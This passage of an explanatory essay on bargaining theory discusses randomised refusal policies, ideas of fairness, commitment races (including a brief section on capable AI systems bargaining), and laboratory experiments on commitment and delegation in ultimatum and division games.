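A proposer who knows this policy does best to offer five dollars. If she offers less, out of greed or honest disagreement, they still reach a deal more than half the time. Harsher policies can create the same incentive but waste more money through rejected offers. For example, if a responder accepted every offer with a probability equal to his share of the money, an equal split would still be her best offer, but he would reject half of all equal splits.

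The ten-dollar game works the same way. If a player yields 62.2% of the time to an opponent who has bound herself to insist, she can expect $4.98, which is less than the five dollars she could expect from an equal split or a coin toss. If her alternative were the mixed equilibrium, which is worth only $3.20 to her, he would have to yield less than 40% of the time to deter her from committing.

Against an opponent the policy fails to deter, a player expects $1.24 instead of the $2 he could have accepted. Whether he gains overall depends on how many opponents it deters. Suppose all of them would demand $8 from a player known to yield. If he adopts the policy, those who foresee it agree to an equal split, and the rest still demand $8. He then does better on average than by yielding if more than about 20% foresee the policy. If he instead refused every demand for $8, more than 40% would have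 to foresee his refusal.

A proposer can protect herself in a similar way. If the responder is bound to reject anything below nine dollars, she can offer nine dollars with probability just under 5/9 and one dollar otherwise. His expected payoff is then less than five dollars, so he would have done better not to bind himself.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the idea at work. Its author, who ran a risk analysis team at a financial technology company, told a manager in advance the chance of staying after each possible performance rating: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for one below average and 50% for being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager did not see the roll. Someone who rolls in private can ignore an unlucky result, so the other side has to trust that they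 would act on it.

### Different ideas of fairness

The policy requires the responder to have some idea of what is fair, and the proposer may have a different one. For such cases, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed, before he suggested randomising, that a player should accept a bargain he considers unfair only if the other player also ends up worse off than under the bargain the first player considers fair.

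In his example, each player gets 8 points without a deal. The first player thinks 12 each would be fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. If the first player accepted the second's split, other opponents would have a reason to adopt similarly convenient ideas of fairness. But the players could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second, which is better for both than no deal. The first can accept this because the second gets less than the 12 the first considered fair, and so has gained nothing by claiming more. The second can accept it for the same reason, since the first gets less than the 11 the second considered fair.

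Random refusal has a similar effect, but the more the players disagree about what is fair, the more often they reach an impasse. Suppose the proposer sincerely believes that she deserves six dollars and offers four. A responder who believes in an equal split refuses about 17% of the time. If he believes that he deserves six, he thinks her fair share is four, so he accepts with a probability just under 4/6 and refuses about a third of the time.

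Players could reduce these losses by revising their ideas of fairness after each refusal. A critic of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), which defends the policy, suggested that revising might make players exploitable again, since a stubborn opponent could teach them to expect less. The critic also argued that without revision, the policy might waste almost as much in a complicated dispute as never giving in. Samin answered that adults facing complete strangers should probably not revise, and certainly not towards an unequal standard.

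Repeated offers cause another problem. If a responder applied the table afresh to each offer, a proposer could start at one dollar and raise her offer by a dollar after each refusal. They would always reach a deal, but on average she would get $8.33 and he $1.67. He could announce that after one refusal he will accept nothing below five dollars, but she could still open with one dollar and fall back on an equal split, which would give her about $7.21. To prevent this, he has to treat a refusal as final or reject all early offers automatically. Making refusals final would also rule out deals that became possible only because one side had learned something new.

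How often a responder should refuse a low offer also depends on what other responders do. Suppose he accepts three dollars 70% of the time, so the proposer expects $4.90, while more generous responders accept it 90% of the time, so she expects $6.30 from them. Yudkowsky calculates that if she can't tell them apart, offering three dollars becomes profitable once more than one responder in fourteen is generous. At the slightly higher acceptance rate in the table, about 1.3% is enough. A responder among people who give in easily therefore has to refuse more often than the basic calculation implies.

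### Opponents who are already bound

A refusal cannot discourage an opponent who has already made an irrevocable choice. One critic of *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who hears the responder's randomized policy and replies that she fixed her offer at 20% before she knew whom she would face. The responder then has to decide whether to follow a policy that can no longer change her offer.

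Samin recommends treating an opponent who behaves like a stone like any other opponent. Wei Dai, who devised an early version of the policy view, objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car will obviously swerve. But if players yield to boulders, opponents have a reason to look like boulders. Another participant added that opponents could also send someone who cannot yield, such as a customer service employee with no authority to change the terms.

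The usual reply is that the boulder's origin matters. Nobody rolled a natural boulder into place to win a concession, so swerving doesn't encourage anyone to roll another. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between a field that yields little grain, which a farmer has no reason to refuse, and a robot designed to demand nine dollars out of ten. Refusing the robot's demand makes it less profitable to build such robots. The policy of refusing also doesn't apply to what Schelling called warnings, such as a bank telling a borrower that it will repossess the house, because a borrower who ignores the warning loses the house.

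This reply assumes that the designer's decision depended on how she expected others to respond. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that capable systems could avoid races by deciding on a policy before examining each other. Its author then found a possible flaw. A player could plan to refuse bound opponents but make an exception for those who bound themselves without knowing about the exception. The player would gain something by yielding to them, and the exception could not have encouraged them to commit. But if players made this exception, others would benefit from committing in ignorance, and the race would start again.

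The author also considered that an opponent who can't simulate a more complex player may still be able to work out some simple part of how that player thinks. If she can foresee that the player will refuse unfair demands, the refusals can influence her. How much influence they have depends on the opponents and has to be determined empirically, because it can't be derived from the arithmetic of random refusal.

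### When both players choose policies

DiGiovanni makes the most general objection, which is that committing to fair demands solves the bargaining problem only if nearly everyone does the same or if opponents choose their best reply to the policy. But a player who adopts the policy refuses to choose a best reply to the opponent, for fear of exploitation, and the opponent may be refusing too.

Suppose each player in the ten-dollar game chooses one of three policies without seeing the other's choice. A *hard* player always insists. A *fair* player splits equally with anyone willing, and yields to a hard player 62.2% of the time. A *flexible* player also splits equally with anyone willing, but always yields to a hard player.

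| | Second is hard | Second is fair | Second is flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First is hard** | 0, 0 | 4.98, 1.24 | 8, 2 |
| **First is fair** | 1.24, 4.98 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **First is flexible** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Both players being fair is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to the hard policy would lose two cents. One player being hard and the other flexible is also an equilibrium. The flexible policy weakly dominates the fair one, because it earns more against a hard player and the same against any other. The fair policy's only advantage is that it discourages opponents from being hard, and it can't do that here because they choose without seeing it. If both players rule out the fair policy for this reason, the four remaining outcomes are those of the ten-dollar game.

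Letting one player see the other's policy first would bring back the first-mover advantage, which need not favour a fair player. A responder could decide that he deserves nine of the ten dollars and accept any lower offer of *q* dollars with a probability just under 1/(10 − *q*). A proposer who offered him five would then expect less than one dollar, so she would do better to offer nine and keep one. A responder can use random refusal to enforce any standard of fairness, including a very unfair one. Critics of *Probabilistic Negotiation* described announcing such a policy as taking the first move.

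Yudkowsky argues that an equal split has a special status because, if most players expect it and refuse at random when offered less, nobody gains by claiming to deserve more. DiGiovanni agrees that fair demands are generally less risky, since a wider range of opponents will accept them, and expects capable AI systems to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But he denies that we can be confident they will, because a system that cared little about the cost of conflict, or felt sure that others would back down, might still prefer a hardline policy.

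Greater intelligence may not remove this uncertainty. Soto gives an example from the board game Go. As a program improves, beating a human becomes easier, but beating a copy of itself does not, because the copy improves too. Better reasoning could likewise help players find ways to cooperate while helping each of them find ways to take more.

Kokotajlo largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of how rational players would behave, but still worried that people might build AI systems based on the standard view, or that the systems might make commitments before they had learned to reason better. The policy view is also still incomplete. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had formally derived a solution for two players who both choose policies, and his own proposal assumes a standard of fairness without deriving one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda focuses instead on safe Pareto improvements,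 which can make a clash less harmful even if the players never agree on who should give way.

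## What do people do when they can bind themselves?

Economists have tested many of these predictions in laboratories, where paid volunteers bargain through software that can make a promise unbreakable. The ordinary ultimatum game is the baseline. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, cite a well-known set of experiments with $10 at stake, in which proposers offered $3.90 on average, and the most common offer was half the money. Responders refused 27% of offers, and refused low offers more often than high ones.

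*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) shows that a greedy demand can leave a player with nothing. In one of its games, the first player demands part of 100 points, and the second player sees that demand before making his own. If the two demands add up to more than 100, both players get nothing. If players cared only about points, the first would demand 99 or 100 and the second would take whatever was left. In practice, many second players demanded more than was left, which amounts to a refusal.

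| First player demands | Second players who refuse | First player can expect | Refusals that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 22% | 50.7 | 23% |
| 70 | 32% | 47.6 | 29% |
| 75 | 35% | 48.8 | 33% |
| 80 | 70% | 24.0 | 38% |

A first player who demanded 65 points could expect to earn about as much as by offering an equal split, and larger demands earned less. The last column gives the refusal rate at which each demand would earn exactly as much as an equal split. Yudkowsky's policy is to refuse slightly more often than that. For demands of up to 75 points, the students came very close to this rate, presumably out of resentment rather than calculation. At 80 points, they refused much more often than this rate.

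### Twelve euros and an unbreakable promise

Chlaß and Miettinen ran their twelve-euro game with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Each student stayed a proposer or responder for 16 rounds and met a new partner every time, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular opponent. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got two euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played only one of three versions, in which nobody could commit, only the responder could, or both could simultaneously. If players care only about money, the proposer should keep all twelve euros when nobody can commit. In the other two versions, the responder should commit to demanding ten euros, and the proposer gains nothing by committing when both can.

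No responder committed to ten euros, although seven proposers demanded ten or more for themselves a total of 39 times. The responders' commitments averaged about €6.40, and the most common was six, an equal split. This average is slightly too high because the statistical method treats a commitment of six as anywhere between €6 and €6.99. When only responders could commit, about 80% of them asked for five or six euros in the later rounds, and most of the rest asked for more. In the version without commitments, by contrast, about 80% of proposers tried to keep more than half once they had some experience.

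When both players could commit, proposers also committed. In the early rounds, some players committed to very little and others to more than half, but both became rarer. By the end, almost everyone in either role committed to five or six euros.

A proposer who keeps committing to six has little reason to stop, because her commitment lowers her payoff only if the responder has committed to more than six. If he has committed to five or six, she gets seven or six euros whether or not she has committed herself. If he has committed to seven, for example, she gets two euros instead of five, but such responders had almost disappeared by the last rounds.

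A proposer's commitment may even help other proposers. Her current responder has already chosen, so it can't influence him, but he may remember the impasse when he meets his next partner. When only responders could commit, the share of responders who asked for more than half stayed at around 20%. When proposers could commit too, that share fell almost to zero, and proposers earned about 38 cents more in the last round than when only responders could commit.

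The ability to commit helped responders without hurting proposers. By the last round, responders earned about €3.60 in the version without commitments and about €6 in each of the two versions with them. Proposers earned roughly €6 in all three. Responders gained because players in the two versions with commitments lost almost no money to refused offers in the late rounds. The chance of agreement rose by one or two percentage points a round in those versions, but did not rise with experience in the version without commitments.

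When only responders could commit, the two roles earned about the same over all 16 rounds, so commitment removed the proposer's advantage but did not give responders one. The paper concludes that responders earned more, but its own test found no significant difference. When both roles could commit, proposers earned 35 cents more than responders on average.

The results show that people who promise at the same time can learn to avoid a clash when an equal split is available to both. They do not test Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction that impasse will be common when promises can fail, because these promises always held.

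### Why responders asked for so little

Slow learning is not a good explanation. In the responder-only version, commitments rose by about one cent a round, so at that rate responders would have needed more than 300 rounds to reach ten euros. Responders also understood from the start that a visible minimum was worth raising. Their commitments in the first round were already well above the minimums that responders set when proposers could not see them.

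Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that dislike of unequal shares, the usual explanation for refusals in the ultimatum game, is enough to explain behavior here. A responder who alone can commit is in almost the same position as an ordinary proposer, so the same sense of fairness should restrain both about equally, but the responders held back much more. Mistakes do not explain the whole pattern either. If players sometimes err, but make costly errors less often, proposers should commit to less than responders when both can commit, but by the last round their commitments were indistinguishable.

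Chlaß and Miettinen favour two other explanations. In the first, *reciprocity*, a player's attitude towards an opponent depends on how much the opponent's move lets her earn. If she can still get more than half the money, she is glad when the opponent earns money. If the most she can get is less than half, she resents every euro the opponent earns. If it is exactly half, she considers only her own earnings.

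Suppose a resentful player counts each euro for the opponent as a loss of two-thirds of a euro. Without commitments, a proposer who offers four euros would keep eight:

- accepting is worth 4 − (2/3 × 8) = −1.33 to the responder;
- refusing gives the proposer two euros, so it is worth 0 − (2/3 × 2) = −1.33.

He is just willing to accept four, and he would refuse three. Now suppose that only the responder can commit, and he commits to seven:

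- giving way is worth 5 − (2/3 × 7) = 0.33 to the proposer;
- an impasse is worth 2.

She chooses the impasse. If he had committed to six, she would have felt no resentment and taken the other six. With the same strength of resentment, a proposer can therefore keep eight euros but a responder can claim only six, which is close to how the students behaved.

This result depends on the two euros that a proposer gets from an impasse. If an impasse paid both players nothing, the same calculation would let the player with the advantage take seven euros in either game. Chlaß and Miettinen did not vary this payoff, so they cannot separate any special resentment of commitments from the effect of a proposer getting more from an impasse.

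For the same reason, a plain dislike of being behind is hard to dismiss. A player with this motive might not mind being ahead but subtract two euros from his payoff for every euro he is behind. As a responder, he would accept an offer of four, because accepting and refusing are both worth −4 to him. As a proposer facing a commitment of seven, he would value giving way at 5 − 4 = 1 and prefer the two euros from an impasse. This simpler motive predicts the same eight and six euros.

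The second explanation is a *concern for equal opportunity*, meaning that players care about how many real choices each of them has. Without commitments, the proposer can choose among a dozen proposals that lead to different payoffs, while the responder can only accept or refuse. The responder may expect money in compensation and refuse an offer that doesn't provide it. If he committed to ten euros, the proposer would have only two distinct payoffs to choose from, which would weaken the responder's claim to compensation.

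Chlaß and Miettinen looked for this motive by giving the students a test of moral reasoning after the game. Without commitments, responders who reasoned more in terms of equal rights set higher minimums, and this link disappeared when responders could commit. In the responder-only version, proposers who reasoned this way kept less for themselves, but the link was weaker when the responder had claimed a lot. Both findings fit the theory, but a third fits less well. In the version without commitments, such proposers began by demanding more for themselves, and the link turned slightly the other way only in the last round.

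The test correlates a style of reasoning with behaviour, which is weaker evidence than directly changing the number of choices would provide. Chlaß and Miettinen also acknowledge that the two theories make closely related predictions. A commitment that rules out the opponent's best payoffs also takes away some of her choices, so the experiment cannot show which of the two losses she minds.

### Learning not to look

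A player who commits to ten of twelve euros has to overcome the other player's sense of fairness. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) describes an experiment that largely avoids this problem, because the best commitment leads to an equal split. In the 100-point game, the second player can commit to not seeing the first player's demand before he makes his own. Like the blindfold in Chicken, this commitment prevents the first player from using a large demand to pressure him into taking the remainder, provided she knows that he won't look. They are in effect choosing at the same time, and 50 each is the obvious outcome.

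Poulsen and Roos analyse the results for 254 students in Copenhagen, who played 15 rounds in fixed roles. When the first player could see whether the second had chosen to look, the share of second players who chose not to look rose from under 40% in the first round to over 85% by the end.

In another version, the first player did not learn whether the second had chosen to look. A secret refusal can't influence her demand, so the second player should look. Most did so from the start, and on average only 18% refused. The table gives averages over all rounds.

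| Second player's choice | Did the first player know? | First player demanded | First player earned | Second player earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to look | Yes | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| To look | Yes | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Not to look | No | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| To look | No | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

A visible refusal to look at the first player's demand raised the second player's earnings by about half. Refusing in secret was the second player's worst choice, because the first player still demanded about 60 points and the second player, unaware of that demand, asked for about 49. This clearly supports Schelling's point that an unseen commitment only gives up flexibility. As in Jena, the player who committed gained by avoiding impasse. First players earned about 46 points whether or not they knew that the second player would look.

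Poulsen and Roos also tested whether deciding early matters when nobody sees the decision. In another version, the second player chose whether to look at the first player's demand after she had made it. On average 11% refused to look, and after the early rounds behaviour was much the same as when he chose secretly beforehand. Deciding early therefore mattered only when she knew his choice before making her demand.

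The students therefore needed practice to see that ignorance could help them, but hardly any to see when information would. Poulsen suggests that they at first believed information is good, as it is in most everyday decisions, and gradually unlearned this. The data on individual players support this explanation. Players who had earned more in rounds when they did not look were more likely to choose not to look again.

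Fairness can't easily explain the slow start. A fair-minded second player had as much reason to refuse to look as a selfish one, and a first player had little to resent in an equal split. Fairness may better explain the size of the first players' demands. Theory predicts a demand of 99 or 100 when the second player looks, but the average was 63. Practice brought the students closer to the predicted commitment, but demands did not move towards the prediction over the 15 rounds. Second players usually rejected a demand of 80, which left the first player with nothing.

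Players may need more than fifteen rounds to learn to commit in a more complicated game. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with a 2006 experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which two firms chose when to set their output. Committing early was the best choice whatever the other firm did, yet a substantial share of players waited, and that share fell only slowly. One possible reason is that these players also had to learn how output affected profits, which is harder to understand than how two people divide 100 points.

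### Penalties that are too small

In most disputes, a negotiator has to decide what to demand and how firmly to bind herself to it. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders in an ultimatum game choose both a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for accepting less. The proposer saw both before making her offer.

A responder's promise to refuse low offers is fully credible only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the minimum he says he will accept. If he says he will refuse anything below six dollars but sets a penalty of only two, he would still gain a dollar by accepting three.

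Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty large enough to bind them, even though proposers were more likely to give way to those who did. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were especially likely to choose a smaller one. Responders might choose a small penalty to leave room for a deal in case the proposer had also set a high minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the smallest share their proposer would take, and the results suggested that leaving room for a deal was not the main reason. Responders in Jena did moderate their commitments when proposers could commit too, but a clash there always led to impasse, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment a responder with a small penalty could still back down.

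### Sending someone else

Schelling's negotiators often bound themselves by sending an agent with fixed instructions. In Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation* (2001), proposers in an ultimatum game received a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. A proposer's offer is already final, so she did not need a delegate in order to commit herself. Responders may have hesitated to refuse because doing so would also hurt the delegate.

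A responder can use a delegate to make a refusal credible. Chlaß and Miettinen report that this worked when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. Fershtman and Gneezy found that when the proposer could not see them, the responder got less than he would have without a delegate, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tough offers. This is worse for the responder than the theory of unseen commitments would suggest, since proposers guessed that the hidden contract was weak instead of ignoring it.

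Delegation can also lead to more generous offers. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers hired agents who competed for the job, and the agents made higher offers than proposers did for themselves. Choy and colleagues conclude that the effect of delegation depends on the responder's power to refuse and on how the agent is paid.

A commitment is also useless if it does not change what the other side does. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms could pay their managers a bonus for sales. In theory each owner should do so, because the bonus commits the manager to producing more and the rival should respond by producing less. Owners rarely chose the bonus, and they were right not to, because when only one manager had a bonus, the managers did not choose the outputs that theory predicts.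 The owners' restraint reflected how the managers played, so it is little evidence of whether the owners understood commitment.

### Holding a final offer in reserve

Bolton and Karagözoğlu studied a bargainer who could decide when to stop negotiating. They had 86 pairs of students play department heads dividing a salary budget. A quiz determined which student was the "high performer", a role that had received 75% of the budget in earlier years. Each pair therefore had two natural divisions to argue about, the earlier 75–25 split and an equal split.

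Some pairs negotiated freely for up to ten minutes. In others, the high performer could interrupt at any point with a final offer, which she could not withdraw and the other player could only accept or refuse. In the remaining pairs, the high performer made one final offer without any discussion.

Being able to make a final offer helped the high performer, but less than standard theory predicts, and most agreements still gave her between half and three-quarters of the money. The students' opening offers still followed the two natural divisions, but players who might face a final offer were more willing to make concessions later. High performers did best when they could make only a final offer, and they were refused less often than proposers in a typical ultimatum game.

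The quiz and the old division may have made an unequal share seem more legitimate, but people don't always accept an advantage that someone has earned. Bolton and Karagözoğlu cite an earlier ultimatum game in which responders refused between 31% and 44% of demands for more than half, even though the proposers had earned the money.

### Private costs, and Chicken

In most of these experiments, both players knew how much money was available and what each would get if they failed to agree. Commitments may do more harm when players lack this information. *To Commit or not to Commit? An Experimental Investigation* (2014) tests a model by Konrad and Thum in which two parties negotiate over contributions to something that benefits both, and each knows only its own costs. The model predicts that they are less likely to agree if one of them commits beforehand, because a player who doesn't know the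 other's costs can easily ask for too much.

Chicken raises a further difficulty because a player cannot soften the demand. Responders in Jena could commit to an equal split, but a player who binds herself to insist in the ten-dollar game has to claim 80% of the money. *"Locking-in" effects during a game of Chicken* (Deutsch and Lewicki, 1970) is an early psychological study of commitment in Chicken. The division experiments also give a rough idea of the risk. In Copenhagen, second players refused 70% of demands that large. If people refused a bound player as often, she would expect only $2.40 from committing first, less than the $3.20 she could expect from the mixed equilibrium without promises.
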